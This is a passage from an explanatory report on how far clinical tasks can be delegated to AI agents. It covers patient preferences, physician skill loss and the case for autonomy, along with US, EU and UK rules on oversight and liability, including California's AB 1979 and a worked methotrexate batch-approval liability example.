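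*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes that physicians keep tasks that involve high-stakes judgement, output that is hard to verify, time-critical consequences or potentially irreversible harm. These criteria cover an uncertain diagnosis in the emergency department well, but they are less suited to consent, which matters even when an operation is low-risk and goes perfectly.

### Reasons that weaken as agents improve

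Clinicians who have seen a patient often know things that are missing from the record, for example that a man with heart failure has started sleeping in a chair. An agent that listens to the visit and receives his weight from home would learn some of this, but someone would still have to examine him. This reason for keeping tasks with clinicians weakens as agents get more information. It is already weak when the physician has no more information than the agent, as when a covering doctor approves a refill for a patient she has never met.

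The severity of errors is a better reason for caution, but clinicians make severe errors too. If physicians missed ten of every 100 dangerous diagnoses and an agent missed five, that severity would be a reason to use the agent. Severity does justify requiring stronger proof. If clinicians make a fatal error once in 10,000 cases, then by the 3/n rule a hospital would need about 30,000 agent cases without one to be reasonably confident that the agent was no worse. A faulty model can also repeat a mistake in every hospital that uses it.

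Clinicians can also accept more error when they can correct it later. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where the patient comes back, but not in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. Better agents would weaken this objection too, but more slowly for rare disasters than for common mistakes.

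### Choices that depend on the patient's values

If the patient's heart failure becomes severe, he could go back to intensive care the next time he can't breathe, or he could stay at home, where drugs would ease the breathlessness but he would probably die sooner. Test results can't show which he should prefer.

A better agent might explain the options more clearly and even predict the patient's choice, but a correct prediction, whether from an agent or a physician, would not be consent. By this argument, the decision stays with the patient, and a clinician is needed only to the extent that the patient wants help making it. An agent could give some of that help, such as answering questions at night or noting what worries the patient most.

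Whoever explains the options can still influence the choice. The Indian eye surgeons kept an AI draft's advice when it was close enough to their own, and a frightened patient is less able than a surgeon to notice that the wording favours one option. Making the AI more accurate wouldn't remove this influence. A clinician can influence the patient too, but she can check what he has understood before anyone acts on his choice.

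### Whether patients want a person

Patients often prefer a person, even when the quality is lower. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* describes a study of consent before surgery in which patients chose between an AI with significantly better information but no physician contact and a physician with worse information. All groups preferred the physician, including those whose consultation had used ChatGPT. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of people offered a free stress diagnosis by a human signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer. Both groups were told that accuracy was the same.

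Most patients accept physicians' use of AI, though. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62% of about 12,650 respondents were positive about facilities that use AI to assist with diagnosis. The figure was 80% among self-described AI experts and 46% among respondents with no knowledge of AI. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviewed nine studies of such preferences and found that most patients wanted a physician who uses AI, while some would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

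Patients' preferences also depend on the task. According to *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, people with diabetes preferred AI for collecting and tracking their data but clinicians for treatment decisions and personal reflection. *Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which most patients sided with the physician when the physician and the AI disagreed about a diagnosis or treatment.

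A patient may like an AI's explanation and still want a physician in charge. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's 78.6% of the time, but they were comparing written answers, not choosing who should look after them.

These preferences are a good reason to offer patients a person, but not to refuse an agent to patients who want one. They could change as people get used to AI. Greater accuracy alone may not change them much, because the surgical patients preferred the physician even though the AI's information was better. None of the questions described here gave people a choice between an agent available tonight and a physician available in six weeks.

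### Someone to answer for the outcome

A German physician told Mache and colleagues, "In the end we are still responsible for what happens." A nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by AI would come to the staff, not to the software. Even if an agent made half as many errors, the staff would still have to answer for those that remained.

However, a person or organisation can be responsible for a result without doing the work. Physicians already act on blood results from automated analysers without repeating the tests, because the laboratory calibrates the machines and takes responsibility for them. A hospital or vendor could take on a similar role for an agent. That arrangement depends on law and contracts, so improving the model can't create it. In the AMA survey, physicians ranked clear liability rules as the most important regulatory step for increasing their trust in AI.

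Physicians also disagree about whether they should be accountable for AI errors. *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* (Alhazmi, 2025) surveyed 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia. While 64% believed AI would always need human oversight in clinical decisions, only 39% thought physicians should be accountable for errors resulting from its use. Many of them therefore want a supervisor who watches the agent without being blamed for its errors. The German clinicians also worried about supervision. One nurse expected never to feel finished with work, because the agent would keep running after her shift.

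### Skills that fade without practice

In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned that AI would lead to a loss of skills. More were somewhat or very concerned about students and residents (70%) than about colleagues (40%) or themselves (28%). Trainees may be at greater risk because they have yet to learn the skills, or physicians may underestimate their own risk. Physicians in their first ten years of practice were more likely to be concerned about their own skills (35%) than those with more than 30 years (21%).

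These answers measure concern about losing skills, not actual loss. But such loss is plausible, and the problem could get worse as agents improve. A resident who only edits good drafts of discharge summaries gets little practice in deciding what belongs in one, and may later miss what a draft leaves out. She would also need to write summaries unaided when the agent is out of service.

Physicians can stay in practice without handling every case themselves. A training programme could have residents write one summary in five before they open the agent's draft, though a hospital that measures only efficiency will be tempted to drop the exercise.

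Some writers use physicians' skill loss to argue for more autonomy for AI. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, investor Vinod Khosla and their co-authors expect the gap between AI and physicians to widen, partly because AI erodes physicians' skills. If they are right, delegation would cause part of the gap, so that part isn't an independent reason to delegate.

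### The case against reluctance

Emanuel, Khosla and their co-authors argue that AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to become better than a physician who uses AI. According to Medical Economics, they cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The guardrailed AMIE test is consistent with their expectation, since physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

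Their five tasks include much of what clinicians say they want to keep, so on this view clinicians' reluctance to delegate could harm patients. That reluctance may reflect habit, outdated experience or professional interest rather than evidence.

Some evidence supports the claim about experience. In a 2023 Medscape survey, two thirds of physicians were concerned about AI driving diagnosis and treatment decisions (Axios, *Majority of doctors worry about AI driving clinical decisions, survey shows*, 2023). In the AMA surveys, the share who see an advantage for patient care has since risen from 65% to 76%. Saudi physicians who used AI tools rated the likelihood of replacement at 3.35 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.85 among those who didn't. Only 26% of Alhazmi's respondents had used AI in the previous year, so many were judging it without recent experience of using it.

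But clinicians who have used AI are still reluctant. The Saudi difference is half a point, and it may exist because enthusiasts are more likely to use AI. Fewer than half of the experienced Australian users rated AI better than a human at diagnosis or treatment planning. Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI aid for choosing antibiotics. All seven thought AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers. They had used a specialised tool and gave the interviews in 2024, so they may feel differently about today's agents.

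Physicians have an interest in keeping work that brings them income, status and control. One of the German physicians told Mache and colleagues that "you slowly lose control over your own work" as the system makes more of the decisions. Money seems to have mattered less to the seven antibiotic prescribers, most of whom expected AI to have no meaningful effect on their income. AI investors also have interests, and neither side's motives determine whether its argument is right.

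The evidence for autonomy also has gaps. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but points out that these tasks don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution, citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which distinguishes what clinicians do from how patients fare. A high score for choosing which tests to order therefore does not yet show that patients live longer.

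The case is strongest for patients who have to wait. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* notes that AI tools are often free or very cheap and are available at any hour, largely regardless of where the patient lives. As an invented example, suppose 100 people need an assessment this month and a clinic's physicians can see 80 of them. Suppose also that physicians get 5% of assessments wrong and the agent gets 10% wrong.

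| Who assesses the patients | Wrong assessments | People not assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians only | 4 | 20 |
| The agent only | 10 | 0 |
| Physicians for 80, the agent for the other 20 | 6 | 0 |

Keeping the task for physicians is safer for the 80 people they can see, but it leaves the other 20 without an assessment. Using the agent for those 20 helps them, even though it makes twice as many errors as physicians, provided that a wrong assessment isn't worse than none. False reassurance about suicide risk or chest pain could be worse than no assessment, because the patient may stop looking for help.

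The arrangement would also create two classes of care. Emanuel, Khosla and their co-authors quote the physician Robert Wachter, who predicts that AI-only care will become medicine's "economy class". A health system that assigns agents to its poorest patients may face less pressure to hire physicians for them.

### The AMA's five responsibilities

The AMA set out its own position the same month in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It lists five enduring responsibilities for physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession, which includes training new physicians.

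The statement is less protective of existing work than many clinicians are. Its stated aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it accepts that work will move to other staff, to patients and to technology. It doesn't list any tasks that must stay with a physician, so a physician could hand over all five tasks in the JAMA article and still claim to exercise clinical judgement, as long as she decided what to do with the results.

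The American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted policies earlier in 2026 that require physician oversight of AI in patient care, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room.

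The statement says that patients should define what they value in care, and that physicians should have a central role in defining which responsibilities remain with physicians. Physicians know the work best, but they also have a stake in which responsibilities they keep. The statement calls for new models of care that improve access but gives no guidance on whether someone who can't get a physician should be able to use an agent without one.

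## Law, licensing and liability

A physician who approves an agent's work makes a decision that the law reserves for licensed people. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that under the state's Medical Practice Act only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. The Act lets physicians use AI as a tool. It doesn't require them to see the patient in person or in real time, provided that remote care meets the standard of care, the skill and care expected of a reasonably careful physician in similar circumstances. A physician may therefore sign an agent's prescription remotely, but the Act doesn't specify how much she must check first.

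### California's AB 1979

An earlier version of California's AB 1979 would have partly specified this, but the final one does not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), they must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. That term covers AI that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It excludes appointment booking, reminders and payment processing, as long as the software needs no licence to do them.

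The duty weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. The table is based on the versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) and the Medical Board of California's analysis of the April text.

| Version | What the organisation had to do |
|---|---|
| Early version | Not use AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
| 23 April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when reviewing and approving it |
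| 2 July 2026 and final | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |

The April wording would have required a physician to use her judgement on each decision she approved, but the final wording requires only that she be able to use it. The statute doesn't mention batch approval, a minimum time for review or the share of errors a reviewer should catch. A physician who signs 30 renewals with one click could have opened any of them, so her clinic can argue that she retained the ability to judge. That argument weakens as the workload grows. If the clinic gave her 15 minutes to approve 300 renewals, she would have three seconds for each, and a licensing board could reasonably doubt that the clinic had preserved her ability to judge them. No board or court has ruled on this because the law isn't in force yet.

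AB 1979 also bars the organisations from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical work that legally requires a licence, and from letting AI perform such work independently. The first three of the five grades of authority look legally safe because a professional still decides. Letting an agent prescribe alone in a California clinic would break the law. The fourth grade, where the action goes ahead unless the physician vetoes it, is uncertain because the statute doesn't define "independently". The ban doesn't name software companies that deal directly with patients, but the Medical Practice Act would still restrict them.

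Neither the duty nor the ban applies to automated documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement. The statute's examples are reminders, help with finding information, and messages about updates to a patient's record. A call reminding the heart-failure patient to weigh himself would be exempt, but deciding whether a 2.5 kg gain is dangerous would not. Notes are harder to classify. Transcribing a visit may involve no judgement, whereas a discharge summary requires someone to choose what the next doctor needs to know. The classification matters less if a physician reviews and signs the summary, because the agent then isn't working independently.

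The state's medical boards can discipline a physician who violates the law. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant board can also ask a court for an injunction. The new section sets no fine of its own and has no provision for compensating patients, who would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

The nurses' union that sponsored AB 1979 also wanted a second law, AB 2575. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* says the two bills together would defend nurses' judgement and hold corporations accountable. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), that bill would have declared that workers who care for patients directly are free to use their professional judgement, and would have restricted retaliation by employers. The governor vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979. Californian hospitals will therefore have to preserve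 nurses' ability to overrule the software, but nurses won't have the extra protection of AB 2575 if their managers punish them for overruling it.

### Messages, professional titles and insurers' decisions

California's AB 3030 (California Legislature, 2024) requires providers who use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

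Approval has a direct legal effect here, but a click alone may not produce it. If a physician reads a drafted reply before sending it, the clinic doesn't have to tell the patient that AI wrote it. If she approves 30 replies from a list of subject lines, she hasn't read them, so the clinic should keep the disclaimer. A voice agent that discusses symptoms has to disclose that it is AI, since nobody can review its sentences before the patient hears them. It also can't introduce itself as a nurse, because the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the state's rules against deceptive professional titles to AI.

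California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity only if a physician or another qualified, licensed professional makes the decision. Software can help, but it must consider the individual patient's history and can't rely only on group data. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* describes similar laws in Washington and Utah. Washington allows AI to assist if it considers the patient's own condition and undergoes regular performance reviews, and Utah requires health professionals to base coverage decisions on independent medical judgment.

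The AMA wants insurers to follow the same principle nationally. In June 2026 its House of Delegates opposed replacing physician review of coverage with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. But an insurer's physician can approve a batch of denials as quickly as a clinic's physician can approve a batch of renewals. Requiring a physician to decide therefore does little for patients unless someone also checks how the decisions are made.

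### The FDA's test of independent review

Federal law separates clinical software that the FDA regulates as a medical device from software that it doesn't. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
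3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The fourth condition matters most for physician approval. Suppose an agent recommends the lower dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The standard rule is to give that dose if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and a raised creatinine level, which is a sign of poor kidney function. If the screen shows the rule and the patient's three values, the physician can check the recommendation in seconds. If it shows only the dose and "94% confidence", she has to accept or reject the recommendation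 without being able to check it on the screen.

The revision also loosened one rule. Previously, software had to offer a range of options to stay outside device regulation. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

Language models make the fourth condition harder to apply because they can give persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Sources that the physician can open, such as the creatinine result, are a safer basis for review. The condition also requires only that she be able to review the basis, so, like AB 1979, it can be satisfied by a design that physicians rarely use as intended.

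An agent that acts doesn't fit the exclusion, because no professional receives a recommendation to review when it sends a prescription to the pharmacy or phones a patient with advice. A pended order that shows its reasons fits better, because it works like a recommendation until the physician signs it. One product can therefore have some functions that count as a device and others that don't. Another part of the same Act exempts scheduling and billing.

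An agent that falls outside the exclusion can still be legal. Its maker may need FDA clearance, or the FDA may choose not to intervene, as it has signalled in Utah. But the rules give vendors a reason to keep requiring a physician's signature, even if it adds little to safety, because it can spare them the cost of clearance.

### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act places more of the responsibility on the system's design. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. That awareness is a weak safeguard, since even physicians with training in AI are prone to the bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training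 and authority. A hospital would have trouble meeting that duty if it had a junior doctor approve an agent's plans without the authority to reject them.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may fall into neither group.

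The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a patient injured by a defective agent can claim against its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts may presume one or both if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove.

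NHS England published England's main guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. It expects clinicians to check the output before they rely on it, and hospitals to assess the product's clinical safety before they deploy it. A tool that summarises a consultation, rather than only transcribing it, is likely to count as a medical device. NHS England also warns that NHS organisations may remain liable for claims arising from a scribe's errors, and that the law is largely untested. Hospitals therefore can't assume that the supplier's contract or the clinician's signature will protect them.

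### The AMA's framework and its November policies

On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a governance framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. The framework is not binding, but a hospital could use it to write its own rules. Kallur's summary in the National Law Review lists four parts. The last column of the table below applies them to a hypothetical agent that prepares prescription renewals.

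| Part | Question | For a renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What clinical function does the AI perform? | Which drugs and patients it covers, and whether it prepares renewals or sends them |
| Evidence and risk | What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails? | Its error rate for each class of drug, and the harm a wrong dose could do |
| Authority and oversight | What may it do, and under what conditions? | Batch approval for moisturisers, one-by-one approval for blood thinners |
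| Accountability | Who is responsible for risks and outcomes? | Named people for the drug list, the approval screen and the signature |

Hospitals are supposed to revisit the middle two parts as they monitor the agent. The central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and kept through continued performance. An agent could therefore gain authority after good results and lose it after a software update. By contrast, AB 1979's ban on independent clinical work stays the same however well an agent performs, until the legislature changes it.

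The framework bases accountability on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Under these criteria, the person who signed is not automatically accountable. For example, a physician has the authority to approve an order but may have no control over what the screen shows her.

The AMA followed this with a separate liability framework at the end of October. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, which make the customer cover the vendor's losses. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes it as a deeper treatment of a subject raised in the earlier guidance.

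On 9 November the House of Delegates adopted part of this as policy. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation. Under the policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician when a defective product injures a patient. Vesti.ru, a Russian outlet relaying an Axios report, adds that the AMA would hold institutions liable if they require staff to use AI.

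Without the protection for declining advice, a physician can face a claim for rejecting a correct recommendation as well as for following a wrong one. Many would protect themselves by agreeing with the software, which would make their approval worthless as a check. But a broad protection could excuse carelessness. If an agent correctly warns that a dose is ten times too high and the physician dismisses the warning without looking, the patient should be able to sue. A narrower law could protect only physicians who record a reason for declining.

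The AMA also opposes licensing software. Its article on the November policy is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, and the AMA says it is drawing a clear line between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. That policy is hard to reconcile with the October principle. If an agent can earn clinical authority through evidence, it will eventually earn enough to do what only a licence now permits. The AMA can reply that a licence holder must also be someone a board can question, suspend and strike off, and that performance alone can't meet this requirement.

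Three days later, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) published a report from a joint forum on accountability. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) lists the report's themes as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The FSMB, whose members license and discipline physicians, adopted recommendations in 2024 that hold physicians responsible for how they use AI. According to the recommendations, a physician who follows a tool's advice without a rationale of her own may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. That is much stricter than AB 1979 and makes it hard to justify signing a batch unread.

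### A wrong dose approved in a batch

Suppose a woman takes 10 mg of methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. Daily doses can stop her bone marrow from making blood cells and kill her. An agent preparing 30 renewals overnight misreads her schedule and drafts an order for 10 mg daily. The approval list shows only "Methotrexate 10 mg, renew". Her physician signs all 30 renewals in 40 seconds, the pharmacy dispenses the tablets, and two weeks later she is in hospital with a severe infection.

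To win a negligence claim in the United States, the patient would generally have to show that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused her injury. The duty is clear because she is the physician's patient, so the dispute would be about whether a reasonably careful physician would have signed without opening the order. The physician could point out that the list hid the schedule and that her colleagues approve renewals the same way. The patient's expert would reply that daily methotrexate is a well-known error and that one more click would have revealed it. The experiments on detection rates would help a physician who read the order and missed the mistake more than one who never opened it, and the audit log would show whether this physician had opened it.

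The physician's employer would usually be liable for her negligence, because employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. In California that employer is often a medical group, since state law limits when hospitals can employ physicians directly. The organisation that set up the agent could also have been negligent in deciding that methotrexate could go in a batch and in choosing how many renewals a physician should handle. If another physician had reported the missing schedule in the spring and nobody fixed it, the patient's case against the organisation would be stronger than her case against the physician. From January 2027 the patient could also argue that the organisation had failed to take the reasonable steps that AB 1979 requires.

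The vendor might be liable for a defective product. The patient could claim that the list was badly designed because it left out the schedule, or that the vendor should have warned customers about drugs with unusual schedules. The vendor could respond that software is not a "product" in the legal sense, which American courts have not settled, or that the hospital configured the list. It could also argue that a trained professional had the last chance to stop the error before it reached the patient. The physician's approval would support that defence even if it did not protect the patient.

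Small changes in the facts would shift the responsibility:

| If, in addition, | the strongest claim would be against |
|---|---|
| the list had shown "daily" in plain view | The physician |
| the hospital had switched off a rule that kept methotrexate out of batches | The hospital |
| a vendor update had removed the schedule from the list without notice | The vendor |
| the pharmacy's software had flagged the daily dose and the pharmacist had ignored it | The pharmacy, along with whoever caused the original error |

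The contract can then change who pays. If a jury awards $1 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the physician, 40% to the hospital group that employs her and 30% to the vendor, the group pays its own share and the physician's, a total of $700,000, and the vendor pays $300,000. But if the group has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it must also reimburse the $300,000, so it pays the full $1 million. The patient receives the same amount either way, but the vendor loses nothing and has less reason to fix the list, though it is the only party able to fix it for every customer. This is the strongest argument for the AMA's campaign against such clauses. A large hospital system may be able to negotiate them away, while a small practice usually has to accept the standard contract.

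The outcome could be different if the claim concerned money instead of an injury, because false claims to Medicare fall under a separate law.

### What vendors and advocates of autonomy want

Companies and hospitals mostly opposed early versions of AB 1979. The Medical Board of California's August analysis lists the health records vendor Epic and the technology industry group TechNet among the opponents, though some positions may have changed after the latest amendments. Kaiser Permanente opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The California Hospital Association objected that the first version would prohibit any AI-enabled tool for any activity involving professional judgement. That wording could have covered a warning that a patient was deteriorating. On the association's behalf, Farouk (2026) argued to legislators in May that AI tools assist clinicians, who stay in charge (*AB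 1979 (Bonta)*). The association became neutral after further amendments (California Hospital Association, *Bill Tracker*).

The objection to the first version was sound, since such a broad ban would have removed useful warnings along with unsafe autonomy. But the claim that clinicians always remain in charge also affects liability. If a hospital tells legislators that its physicians keep full authority over every decision, a physician will find it harder to argue later that she had no real chance to review what she signed.

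Vendors can reasonably argue that they shouldn't carry all the liability. They don't examine patients, can't see how a hospital staffs its approval queue, and may not know that a customer has changed the settings. These are reasons to divide responsibility according to what each party controls, but they don't justify a contract that moves the vendor's own share to the customer.

Advocates of autonomy reject the idea that a person should have to approve. In a JAMA article, Vinod Khosla, Ezekiel Emanuel and their co-authors predict that AI alone will outperform physicians who use AI. They also predict that it will be ready for real cognitive work across "maybe many" medical workflows by 2030, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. One co-author, Neal Khosla, runs the healthcare company Curai Health. If they are right, AB 1979 will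 eventually forbid Californian clinics from using the safer option. Congress could change federal law through a bill such as H.R. 238, but states would still control who may practise medicine.

Autonomy would also require someone to take over the liability that physicians carry now. A vendor that believes its agent is safer than a physician could accept that liability and insure against it. If one renewal in 10,000 led to an injury that cost $500,000 in compensation, the vendor would need $50 per renewal to cover its claims, far more than the $4 that Doctronic charges in Utah. At one injury per million renewals, it would need 50 cents. An insurer that sold cover at that price would be risking its own money on the agent's safety, which is better evidence of safety than a vendor's statement that a physician remains responsible.
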